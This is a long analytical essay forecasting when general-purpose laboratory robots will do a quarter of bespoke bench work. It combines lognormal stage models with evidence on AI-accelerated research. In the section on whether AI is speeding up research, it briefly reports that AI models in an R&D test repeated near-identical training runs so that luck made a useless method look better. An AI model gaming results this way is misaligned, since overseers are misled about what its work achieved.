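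Within universities, Fox and Martens expect computational groups, screening users and trainees to adopt automation readily, and laboratories with "highly bespoke or artisanal protocols" to be slower. This complicates the forecast because those slower laboratories do a large share of the work it covers. They hesitate mainly because they would have to give up hands-on control, write out their protocols formally and trust results they didn't produce themselves. A robot that learned by watching could spare them much of the writing, but they would still have to trust its results.

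A typical university laboratory might therefore first use a general-purpose robot through a central facility or a remote service, then rent one, and buy one only when it cost much less than employing a technician. Remote services would have to avoid the shipping and troubleshooting problems that drove customers away from the first cloud laboratories.

### How the date depends on the threshold

A calculation shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose early adopters do 30% of all bespoke hours and typical laboratories do the other 70%. Among early adopters, robots do 1% of the hours one year after the first sale, and the odds that a robot does a given hour then double every year. (Odds of one to three mean a share of a quarter.) Typical laboratories reach 1% after four years, and their odds double every 18 months. These inputs are guesses, chosen to give the usual S-shaped adoption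 curve, in which the share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

| Robots' share of bespoke hours | Early adopters | Typical laboratories | All laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 3.4 years | 7.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 9.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 25% | 6.0 years | 11.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 7.6 years | 13.9 years | 12.1 years |

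Raising the threshold from 1% to 50% delays the overall date by about ten years. Early adopters reach the 25% threshold more than five years before typical laboratories.

The 25% date also depends heavily on how bespoke work is now split between early adopters and typical laboratories. If typical laboratories adopted half as fast, with their odds doubling every three years, the 25% date would be less than a year later, because early adopters would account for nearly all of that 25%. The 50% date would be about eight years later. But if early adopters do only 15% of bespoke hours, they can't reach 25% on their own. The 25% date would then be about 10 years after the first sale, or 15 if typical laboratories adopted at the slower rate. A survey of who does bespoke bench work, and for how many hours, would improve the forecast more than another survey of who owns a robot.

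Eight years from the first sale seems a reasonable central estimate for adoption, with an 80% interval of three to twenty years. This is slightly shorter than the calculated figure because laboratories will probably own less capable robots before the first qualifying product goes on sale, and a software update might make some of those qualify. If that happened to many robots at once, or if AI companies built very large facilities, adoption could take as little as three years. It could take twenty or more if universities kept relying on students, or if specialised machines took over the easier work first and left the robots only the hardest. The 10% chance of more than twenty years includes the possibility that general-purpose robots never do a quarter of the work.

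## Combining the stages into one forecast

General-purpose robots can't do a quarter of bespoke bench work until someone has built one, turned it into a product and persuaded laboratories to use it. The total delay is therefore

T = C + P + A

C, P and A are the lengths, in years, of the capability, product and adoption stages. Nobody knows these lengths, so each has to be a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible length is. Adding the distributions doesn't give the same answer as adding best guesses.

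### Why the distributions are lopsided

A stage can take several times as long as expected, but it can't take less than zero time, so a bell curve, which is symmetric, is the wrong shape for its length. The central estimate for adoption was eight years, with a 10% chance of more than twenty. A bell curve with those values would also give a 10% chance that laboratories adopted the robots at least four years before they went on sale.

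A lognormal distribution avoids this problem. The logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so a stage with a median of six years is as likely to take more than twelve years as less than three. This suits work whose difficulty is uncertain by a multiple, such as when nobody knows whether robots need ten or a hundred times as much training data. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) uses lognormals for building work because durations can't be negative and tend to run long. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports evidence for lognormals in data on real construction delays.

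Software projects show the same pattern. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) compared estimated and actual times for a set of tasks. The median task took exactly as long as its developers had estimated, but the average ratio of actual to estimated time was 1.81, because a few tasks took many times longer than estimated. The overruns were more extreme than a lognormal would predict. In the model he fitted, one task in 100 takes at least 32 times its estimate. This is only one dataset, but developing robot hands is less familiar work than most software, so a lognormal may well understate the chance of a very long delay.

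AI forecasters also allow for very long delays. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI progress into stages and simulates them many times with different inputs. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, estimated when AI would be able to do all of an AI developer's coding. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

Adding the medians of lopsided distributions gives the wrong median for the total. Bernhardsson uses the example of a task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, which has a median of one week. If two such tasks are done one after the other, the nine equally likely totals are 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. Their median is 2.5 weeks, although the two tasks' medians add up to 2. The total is higher because a late task can add a whole week, while an early one saves at most half a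 week.

### A worked illustration

The numbers below illustrate the method and are not a forecast. The median lengths are 6 years for the capability stage, 2.5 for product and 5 for adoption. The last two are shorter than the three and eight years estimated in the sections on those stages. The spread of each stage is σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of its length. The stages are independent, so a long delay in one doesn't make a long delay in another more likely.

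For a lognormal with median m,

mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

variance = mean² × (exp(σ²) − 1)

| Stage | Median (years) | σ | 80% interval (years) | Mean (years) | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6 | 0.7 | 2.4 to 14.7 | 7.7 | 37.2 | 68% |
| Product | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4% |
| Adoption | 5 | 0.6 | 2.3 to 10.8 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 28% |
| Total | About 15 | 0.43 | About 9 to 26 | 16.5 | 55.0 | 100% |

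Means always add, and so do the variances of independent stages, which gives a total mean of 16.5 years and a total variance of 55. The median and the interval are harder, because no simple formula describes the sum of several lognormals. The usual shortcut is to treat the sum as a single lognormal with the right mean and variance. According to *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015), Fenton proposed this in 1960, and R. I. Wilkinson had already used it at Bell Labs in the 1930s. If M is the total mean and V the total variance,

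σ² of the total = ln(1 + V/M²) = ln(1 + 55/16.5²) = 0.184

median of the total = M × exp(−0.184/2) = 15.0 years

The square root of 0.184 is 0.43. Dividing and multiplying the median by exp(1.28 × 0.43), or about 1.73, gives an 80% interval of 8.7 to 26.1 years.

Adding the three medians would give 13.5 years, but in this example the robots have only about a 40% chance of reaching the threshold by then. A forecaster who added medians would therefore predict too early a date, even if none of the estimates for the individual stages were optimistic.

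*Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) warns that the shortcut can be inaccurate when there are few terms or the spread is wide, especially at the extremes. This forecast has only three terms, but adding the distributions numerically gives a median of 14.9 years and an interval of 9.1 to 25.6, so the shortcut's error is about half a year at most, much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

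### Which stage contributes most of the uncertainty

The capability stage accounts for 68% of the variance, so in this example new evidence about capability could narrow the forecast most. The standard deviation of the total is 7.4 years. Knowing the exact length of the capability stage would reduce it to 4.2 years, knowing that of the adoption stage would reduce it to 6.3, and knowing that of the product stage would barely change it. A funder who believed these inputs should pay for tests of robots on unfamiliar protocols before studies of how much laboratories would spend on a robot.

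The shares don't show how easy the evidence is to get. Researchers could test today's robots on a fixed set of protocols next month, but they can't observe how laboratories adopt a product until it exists.

The most uncertain stage also tends to cause the longest delays. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) explains that an extremely large sum of lognormals usually comes from one very large term rather than several moderately large ones. With the inputs above, the capability stage has a 10% chance of taking more than 15 years by itself, compared with about 3% for adoption and close to zero for the product stage. So if the robots arrive very late, the most likely reason is that nobody could build one for a long time.

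These conclusions depend on the inputs, and a reasonable change to one input reverses them. If adoption instead has the median of eight years and the interval of three to twenty years estimated earlier, and the other inputs stay the same, it accounts for about 67% of the variance and capability for 31%. The total median rises from 15 years to nearly 19. The best use of money might then be a survey of bespoke bench hours. The 68% figure reflects the chosen inputs and is not a finding about robotics.

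Models of AI progress can be just as sensitive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because a single input can move its date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That input describes whether the time horizons of AI models grow faster than exponentially, and METR's researcher doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely. The time-horizon calculation for laboratory robots has the same weakness, because it assumed a steady doubling time.

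The forecast also depends on how the model is structured. When the AI Futures Project improved its model, its median date for automated coding moved three to five years later, and the improvements changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI did. Lifland then added well over a year to the model's estimate, partly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. A three-term model of laboratory robots deserves at least as much caution.

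### Stages that overlap

The sum assumes that each stage begins when the previous one ends. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects development and use to overlap. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview from September 2025, he said developers will put robots to work once the robots do something useful, rather than finish everything in the laboratory and then sell "a robot in a box". He expects the robots to improve with experience. His median for a robot that can run a household by itself was 2030, but he said he thinks more about when this cycle of use and improvement will start.

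If O is the number of years during which two stages run at once,

T = C + P + A − O

Two years of overlap between stages would lower the illustration's median from 15 years to 13. Subtracting the overlap, O, is correct only if the estimates for the separate stages ignore it. The estimates of three years for the product stage and eight for adoption already allow for overlap, so subtracting O would count it twice.

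Early sales also help less if the robots all do the same thing. Levine gives the example of a car factory robot that makes a million welds a month, from which a company would mostly learn to weld cars (Peterman's *Sergey Levine*). He thinks companies can start sooner with predictable tasks but learn less from each hour of work. Laboratory robots sold to fill plates would be easy to deploy early, but developers would learn very little from them about getting a limp mouse into a stereotaxic frame.

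### Stages that are late together

The least realistic assumption in the illustration is that the lengths of the three stages are independent. Better AI would shorten all three by helping robots learn new movements, companies connect instruments and biologists give instructions. A collapse in investment would lengthen all three. One stage can also directly affect later ones. If the first robot to pass the test needs delicate, very expensive hands, it will take longer to turn into a product, and laboratories will be slower to buy it.

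The interval is wider if stages tend to run late together. The variance of the total is then the sum of the stages' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. In the illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of stages raises the total variance from 55 to 94. The mean stays at 16.5 years, but the 80% interval widens from about 9–26 years to about 7–29 years. The median falls slightly, to 14.2 years, because stages also tend to finish early together.

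A long capability stage gives companies more time to prepare the product, which would shorten the product stage and narrow the interval. The effect would be small because the product stage is already the shortest of the three. The shared influence of AI progress and investment is probably stronger, so an interval that treats the stages as independent is probably too narrow.

### A robot that never arrives

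Every lognormal eventually reaches 100%, which means the illustration assumes that the robots will arrive at some point. They might not. Bernhardsson's software model implies an infinite average overrun, which he interprets, loosely, as a sign that some tasks are essentially impossible. Stretching the distribution to cover that possibility would distort the dates for the cases in which the robots do arrive. It is cleaner to give it a probability of its own, q:

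probability of arrival within t years = (1 − q) × F(t)

F(t) is the stage model's probability of arrival within t years. If q is 10%, an illustrative figure, the chance of arrival within 15 years falls from 50% to 45%, and the median moves from 15 years to 16. The 80% interval then has no upper end, because 10% of the probability has no date. If q is 20%, the median is about 17 years.

q covers both outright failure and technologies that arrive in a form their promoters didn't describe. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks gives flying cars as an example of the latter. The term once meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, but companies now use it for electric helicopters without wheels. One company's chief executive told him it had sold six, at four million dollars each. Brooks also notes that Waymo's driverless taxis depend on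 remote staff who can give a car instructions when its software can't resolve a situation, and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

Something similar could easily happen in biology. Companies might sell laboratory robots that call a remote technician whenever a cap sticks, or that work well only with specially designed tubes. Biologists might be happy with either, but neither would pass the capability test. The appropriate q is therefore smaller for readers who care about how much bench work people still do than for those who care about the test.

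In 2025, Brooks forecast only that robot hands would still be poor beyond 2036. Although he is a well-known sceptic, he had predicted in 2018 that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, with "(I hope!)" beside the date, by 2040, about 14 years from now.

### When linked machines get there first

Specialised machines directed by AI could take over much of the work before general-purpose robots do. If S is the time until such machines do a quarter of today's bespoke hours, the wait for machines of any kind to do a quarter is roughly the smaller of S and T. It could be shorter, because the two kinds might reach a quarter together, with each doing an eighth.

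Having two routes can bring the date forward by several years. If S had the same distribution as T in the illustration and were independent of it, the chance that at least one route succeeds within 15 years would be 75%, and the median wait would be about 12 years. Assuming independence probably overstates the benefit, since a slowdown in AI would delay both routes.

S could be much later than that if Carroll (2026) is right. In *for automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, he expects AI to speed up automation without changing which kinds of procedure it reaches. Linked machines might then do an enormous amount of biology but only a small share of the work that is now bespoke.

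Carroll also describes a shift in funding that the model leaves out. Over the years, he has found it somewhat harder to get money for projects that depend on rare, hands-on procedures. A large dataset is easier to explain to investors and grant-makers, and biotech companies have been short of money since 2022. Automation could strengthen the preference for large-scale projects by making them cheaper. Bespoke hours might then shrink because nobody funds them, and general-purpose robots could reach 25% of the remaining hours with fewer machines. But companies would have less reason to build robots for a shrinking market, so the date could move earlier or later.

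### Brooks's four time scales

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, August 2026) argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long Brooks thinks it takes | Nearest part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Capability |
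| Hype | Can take off within a year | None |
| Deployment, from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Adoption |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Beyond the forecast |

Brooks writes that once a technology works in the laboratory, there is often a gold rush in which variations on the same idea appear every six months or so. Someone who sees this may assume that everything else will move at the same pace. The rapid run of robot foundation models since 2024 looks a lot like such a gold rush, so it would be a mistake to estimate P or A from it. Levine is more optimistic but partly agrees. He says robotics is still working out which methods to scale up, so its progress isn't yet as predictable as progress in language models has been.

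Brooks's long deployment times would make the total much longer. If the median adoption time in the illustration were 20 years and the other inputs stayed the same, the median total would be about 31 years, with an 80% interval of about 17 to 56 years. Adoption would account for 86% of the variance.

But twenty years seems too long for the threshold used here, because Brooks is describing mass adoption, and the adoption stage ends when robots do a quarter of one kind of work in one small field. Some of his examples also include time that belongs to earlier stages. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and 39 years later, in 2026, Waymo was licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. For most of that time, no car could drive itself well enough for a company to sell rides in it. Hardware can also spread faster than he suggests, as the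 AutoAnalyzer did in large hospital laboratories.

A reader commented under the essay that these cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different mistake" and that people had made it in all of his examples.

Some evidence supports the reader's view. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) studied 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of this fall may be an illusion, because a technology invented in 2005 hasn't had time to show a 50-year lag. The newer technologies in the study are also largely digital or related to renewable energy, and arriving in a country is much easier than doing a quarter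 of the work there. Still, the study makes it hard to defend using the same delay for every period.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, goes much further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He thinks the machinery is good enough, because people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s and now perform surgery that way. He expects such AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. He writes that nobody knows whether this kind of AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that compared with this uncertainty "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error". In the model, this would mean that nearly all the variance comes from capability.

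Remote surgery suggests that better control could get a lot out of existing hardware, which supports a short capability stage. Binder's case for quick adoption is less convincing for university laboratories. A robot that behaved like a skilled new technician would need little installation or programming, but a professor would still have to find the money for it and might prefer a student who costs less. Denain and Rivière add that software can be copied almost instantly but every robot has to be manufactured, so even if robots' abilities leapt overnight, buyers would have to wait for the robots to be built. If adoption could take anywhere from three to twenty years, the forecast should include that uncertainty.

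Levine responds to the comparison with self-driving cars by pointing to three differences. He told Patel that when Google began its project in 2009, computers were bad at making sense of unfamiliar scenes, and no car could have worked out what a slippery-floor sign implied, whereas today's models can. He also thinks robots that handle objects can learn from their mistakes more easily than cars can, because a dropped dish is much less serious than a crash. In the Peterman interview, he added that a robot foundation model needs far less hand-written software than a traditional self-driving car. He expects useful robots in less than ten years. If they take longer, he thinks the most likely reason will be the difficulty of getting from 95% reliability to nearly 100%.

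Levine's point about mistakes applies less well to biology. He says it is pretty obvious when a robot has folded a T-shirt badly, so the robot can correct the error and learn from it, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice. Contamination in a cell culture may also go unnoticed. Laboratory robots might therefore avoid the delays caused by the weak AI of 2009 but still spend years on the last few percentage points of reliability.

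## How faster robotics progress would move the date

Robotics could progress much faster without moving the adoption date very far. In the illustrative model, the median wait until general-purpose robots do a quarter of bespoke bench work is about 15 years. The wait would fall to 11.7 years if developers finished the capability stage twice as fast, and would still be about 8 years if a robot passed the capability test tomorrow.

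### Why the later stages set a floor

The speed-up factor, s, is how many times faster a stage goes than on the existing trend. A capability stage that would have taken C years takes C/s. When s is 2, the mean length of the stage falls from 7.7 years to 3.8, and its variance falls from 37.2 to 9.3. The other two stages stay the same, so the total has a mean of 12.7 years and a variance of 27.1. With the lognormal shortcut, the median is 11.7 years.

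| Speed of the capability stage | Median capability stage (years) | Median total (years) | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing trend | 6 | 15.0 | 8.7 to 26.1 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 11.7 | 7.0 to 19.4 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 to 15.1 |
| Instant | 0 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 14.2 |

Doubling the speed of robotics progress moves the date 3.3 years earlier. Further increases in speed can move it only another 3.7 years, because companies still need time to make a product and laboratories need time to adopt it. A doubling also lowers the upper end of the interval by nearly seven years, because most of the very long waits in the model occur when the capability stage is long.

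The floor is higher if adoption is slower. Using the earlier estimate for adoption, a median of eight years with an interval of three to twenty, the total is nearly 19 years without any speedup in robotics. Doubling the speed of capability progress would reduce it to about 15 years, and having a capable robot immediately would reduce it to about 11.

The floor doesn't matter to someone who is mainly worried about the first capable robot, for instance because untrained people might misuse it. Doubling the pace of robotics progress would cut the median wait for that robot from six years to three.

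### Where the extra speed could come from

Robotics could progress faster because of more money and data, AI that automates robotics research, better simulation, or cheaper hardware. These causes affect the stages differently.

| Source of speed | Capability | Product | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money and data | Large, if the growth continues | Pays for facilities and repair staff | Could pay for robots in universities |
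| AI that automates robotics research | Potentially very large | Faster software and integration | Little direct effect |
| Better simulation | Large for planning, smaller for contact | Some testing before delivery | Almost none |
| Cheaper hardware | Small | Makes a competitive price easier | Large where budgets are tight |

A one-time increase in funding would bring the date forward less than sustained growth in funding would. Suppose a robot needs 64 times as much training data as developers have now, and the amount they have doubles every year. The stage would then take six years. If a rich company immediately doubled the data, the stage would take five years, a speed-up factor of only 1.2. For a factor of two, the data would have to double every six months for three years.

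Early sales might produce growth like that. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected questions in AI safety, describes data as the main constraint and suggests this could change quickly as companies deploy more robots. It raises the question of whether there is a feedback loop in which a company with more customers collects more data and builds better robots. The loop would help with bespoke work only if the early robots did varied tasks.

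Cheaper hardware would help much more at the product stage. In the earlier price example, halving the robot's purchase price to $75,000 lowers the cost of a useful hour from $50 to $38. Cheaper hardware would save less on data collection, because a person still has to be paid to operate the robot. If the operator costs an assumed $25 an hour and the machine $10, halving the purchase price lowers the cost of an hour of recordings from $35 to $32.

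Simulation can produce practice data without an operator, and developers can make more of it by buying more computing power. Peike Li therefore thinks this data could speed up robot learning more than adding remote operators could. But Li also points out that the AI models that generate these simulations are weakest at contact and deformation. A generated video can convincingly show a hand gripping a mug that would slip in reality. Bench work is full of contact, from tightening caps to getting a limp mouse into a frame. Better simulation would probably teach robots to plan a protocol and find their way around instruments well before it taught them to do these tasks.

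### Late starts and work that nobody can hurry

The speed-up might not begin immediately. If it begins after t years, a capability stage that would have lasted longer than that takes

C′ = t + (C − t)/s

If the pace of robotics progress doubles after three years, a six-year stage takes 4.5 years, because the first three years pass at the old speed and the other three take half as long. A stage that would have finished within three years doesn't change. With this delay, the median total in the full model is about 13 years instead of 11.7.

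Some of the work may also be impossible to speed up. If only a share f of it can go faster,

C′ = C(1 − f + f/s)

If half the work in a six-year stage goes ten times as fast, the stage takes 3.3 years, and the median total is about 12 years. Even if that half took no time, the stage would still take three years, the same as if all the work went twice as fast.

A tenfold speed-up that started after three years would also cut a six-year stage to 3.3 years. If robotics turned out to be much harder than expected, and the stage would take 15 years without a speed-up, it would take 4.2 years with the late start but 8.3 years if half the work couldn't be hurried. The late start would save more time because all the work left after year three would go ten times faster, while in the other case 7.5 years of work would take just as long however good AI became.

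In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to a hypothetical three-year biology project. It has 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three months of waiting for biological processes. Making the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster cuts the project to 3.6 months. The waiting still takes three months, so its share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

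Waiting for test results could also limit how much AI speeds up the development of laboratory robots. Suppose each round of improvement takes eight days, three to design and program the robot and five to find out whether the cells it handled survived. If AI did the design and programming ten times as fast, a round would take 5.3 days, so development would go only about 1.5 times as fast.

### The case for a large acceleration

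Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could eventually make physical production grow extremely fast, because robots would help build more and better robots. Forethought expects this growth to start later and more slowly than rapid progress in AI software, because physical tasks are more varied, data about them is expensive and factories take time to build. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

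In the first phase, AI would direct human workers. People could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that better workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold.

In the second phase, robots would replace those workers. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, but Forethought estimates that it could initially double in about a year. One of its methods starts from US manufacturing output in 2022, which was worth about half of the sector's physical capital. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce goods worth as much as their capital. Running the factories around the clock under very good AI management would shorten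 this to a year or less.

The other method starts with a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories raises the doubling time of the robot stock to between one and two years, and cheap AI management lowers it to about one. Forethought trusts this method less and allows for a doubling time of "a few years". It expects growth to speed up with experience, with the growth rate doubling after the stock has doubled between one and five times.

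This case is more relevant to the supply of robots than to the capability stage. Its calculations start when AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they assume that developers have solved most of the problem. They also depend on a growth rate that nobody has yet seen for robots.

If simple grippers are good enough, supply probably won't be the main limit on adoption, so a faster robot industry might bring adoption forward by only a year or two. The effect could be much larger if supply were holding laboratories back. Growing from 12,500 suitable robots to the 400,000 that laboratories might need for a quarter of bespoke work would take five doublings. That is 30 years at six years per doubling, but five years at one year per doubling.

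Forethought's first phase could shorten the capability stage, though the note doesn't cover this. If AI coached technicians through bench work, the cameras used for coaching would record the footage of skilled people that robot developers lack. The cameras wouldn't capture the force readings that developers also lack, and laboratories would have to agree to share the footage.

### The case for physical limits

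Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that forecasts of rapid robotics progress rarely say which problems AI would have to solve. A language model can practise mathematics cheaply inside a computer, while a robot has to move real objects and may break them. AI researchers might invent better training methods, but somebody would have to test them on real robots. Google once ran a room of robot arms that practised continuously, and later closed it.

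The magazine's second argument is that even with perfect software, current robot hands are too weak and have too few sensors to do everything a person does. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, compared with nine for a NASA robot hand and four for the Shadow hand, a well-known research model. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the magazine cites for comparison have 17 and 94 sensors.

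Britain's research agency ARIA is funding possible solutions. One group is making an electronic skin from a material that responds to force, combined with strain and temperature sensors. Another is stacking layers of liquid droplets and electrodes that contract when a current passes through them and could move small finger joints. AI could suggest materials and layouts, but engineers would still have to make each part and test whether it survived a month of heavy use. The magazine expects good AI to reduce the number of these build-and-test cycles but not eliminate them.

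The argument that robots need more strength is weak for laboratory work, because pipettes, plates and mice weigh far less than a four-kilogram limit. The argument that they need a better sense of touch is stronger, since one robot learned to open tube caps only when its training data included force readings. But force sensors already exist, so this result suggests a shortage of force data more than a need for artificial skin.

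A reader who replied to the magazine raised the best objection, which is that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so an AI much more capable than people should be able to do the same. Nobody would first have to develop a separate robot model. If this is right, the hardware only needs to be good enough for a skilled operator.

Researchers could check that part of the argument now by asking experienced technicians to carry out the capability test's protocols by remote control, using the best available robot. If the technicians succeeded, better control would be enough and physical limits would hardly delay the capability stage. If they failed, researchers would learn which steps needed better hands, though a poor camera view or a slow connection could also cause failures. People recording training demonstrations have already used remote control to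 draw up and inject liquid with a syringe, so at least some delicate work is possible.

Today's AI models are much worse at controlling robots than the ones imagined in the reply. The coding agent, which had no robot training, took 49 minutes to work out how to lift a bottle cap. A system that could do it in ten seconds on its first try would be good evidence for a very fast capability stage.

Testing time is the hardest limit to get around, because AI can't make contamination show up in a culture any sooner. Testing would take months or a few years, depending on how many rounds developers need, so it isn't a reason to expect a delay of several decades.

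### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The best current evidence comes from research on AI itself, and it is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

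Both statements could be right. If coding took a fifth of a project's time and AI made the coding ten times as fast, the whole project would go only about 1.2 times as fast. Kavukcuoglu gave no speed-up factor, and an AI lab can release models more often without improving them faster. The written finding is therefore better evidence about Google's pace up to October.

METR, an outside research group, found a larger effect during 11 weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

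Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and says METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

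If the whole capability stage for laboratory robots went 1.3 to 3 times faster, the median total in the illustration would fall from 15 years to between 13.5 and 10.5 years. There is no evidence yet that AI has sped up robotics by that much.

AI systems are still poor at inventing new methods by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The better result achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after adjustment for slower training. Newer models that probably remembered the paper also failed to match its result. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

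Both of the original models also repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. This would be a serious problem in robotics, where researchers often test a task only ten times. A robot that succeeds half the time on average has a 17% chance of succeeding in at least seven of ten trials. If an AI researcher ran five such tests and reported only the best, the chance of reporting at least seven successes would rise to 61%.

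Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research soon anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if one naively extends the trend. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

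Ryan Greenblatt is more cautious in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecast from early 2026. He puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice his earlier estimate. His median is early 2031 for a weaker milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to AI from 2020. When he applies the same test to a much wider set of activities, including manufacturing, mining, and research in robotics and biotechnology, his median is late 2034.

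The gap between Greenblatt's two medians is nearly four years. He warns that such a gap overstates the typical wait when the distribution of delays is skewed, and he expects a shorter wait if AI research is automated early. His forecast therefore supports a delayed but substantial speed-up in robotics, although the wider event covers so much that the forecast is weak evidence about bench work in particular.

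### Why better software may not mean better robots

AI companies could improve their chatbots very quickly without improving robots much. Michael describes the two fields as only weakly coupled. Robotics companies use small vision-language models to understand instructions and recognise objects, and existing models already do this well enough. Better models don't fix the shortage of movement data, so they don't usually lead directly to better robots.

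The difference in how easily AI can check its work may matter even more. Greenblatt found that when results were easy to check, AI systems could complete software projects that would take people months. The AI writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats this thousands of times, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He thinks AI does much worse when it can't easily check the result itself, even if its developers can.

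Laboratory tasks differ a lot in how easily a robot can learn them by trial and error. A robot can weigh the liquid it has dispensed within seconds, so it could practise pipetting all night and correct its own mistakes. Contamination takes longer to detect, and each failed mouse operation uses up an animal. AI-run research should therefore speed up progress in pipetting much more than in sterile culture or surgery. The capability test includes a range of protocols, so the skills that improve more slowly could determine when a robot passes.

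This argument is weaker if AI becomes good at learning from very few expensive experiments. A good human researcher can learn a lot from one failed culture, and an AI with similar judgement could need fewer rounds of experiments. Greenblatt thinks that, at the current rate of progress, AI is at least several years away from using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts. Such an AI might also control robots directly, as the reader of Inference Magazine suggests, and the weak connection between chatbots and robots would then matter much less.

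### Whether AI could also shorten the later stages

Capable AI could shorten the product stage by doing the work that now needs automation engineers. Anthropic's hardware standard is an early step in that direction. AI could also write manuals, find faults and help customers remotely. In the price example, a robot that needs 12 minutes of human supervision an hour costs $80 per useful hour. If AI took over three-quarters of that supervision at negligible cost, the price would fall to $50, the same as a technician's.

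Companies would still need time to find out how parts wear. Doubling the speed of the product stage seems plausible, but a tenfold speedup would require companies to finish most of the work before any robot passed the capability test.

Adoption depends more on people. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers what could limit faster research. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it a major or crucial one. One said the high initial cost would require "phenomenal trust in results". Eight is a very small sample, but their answers fit the slow spread of earlier laboratory machines.

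New laboratories run by AI could avoid much of this resistance, because a company building one wouldn't have to persuade professors to change how they work. However, an AI designing its own experiments might choose ones that suit specialised machines, and that work wouldn't count towards the threshold.

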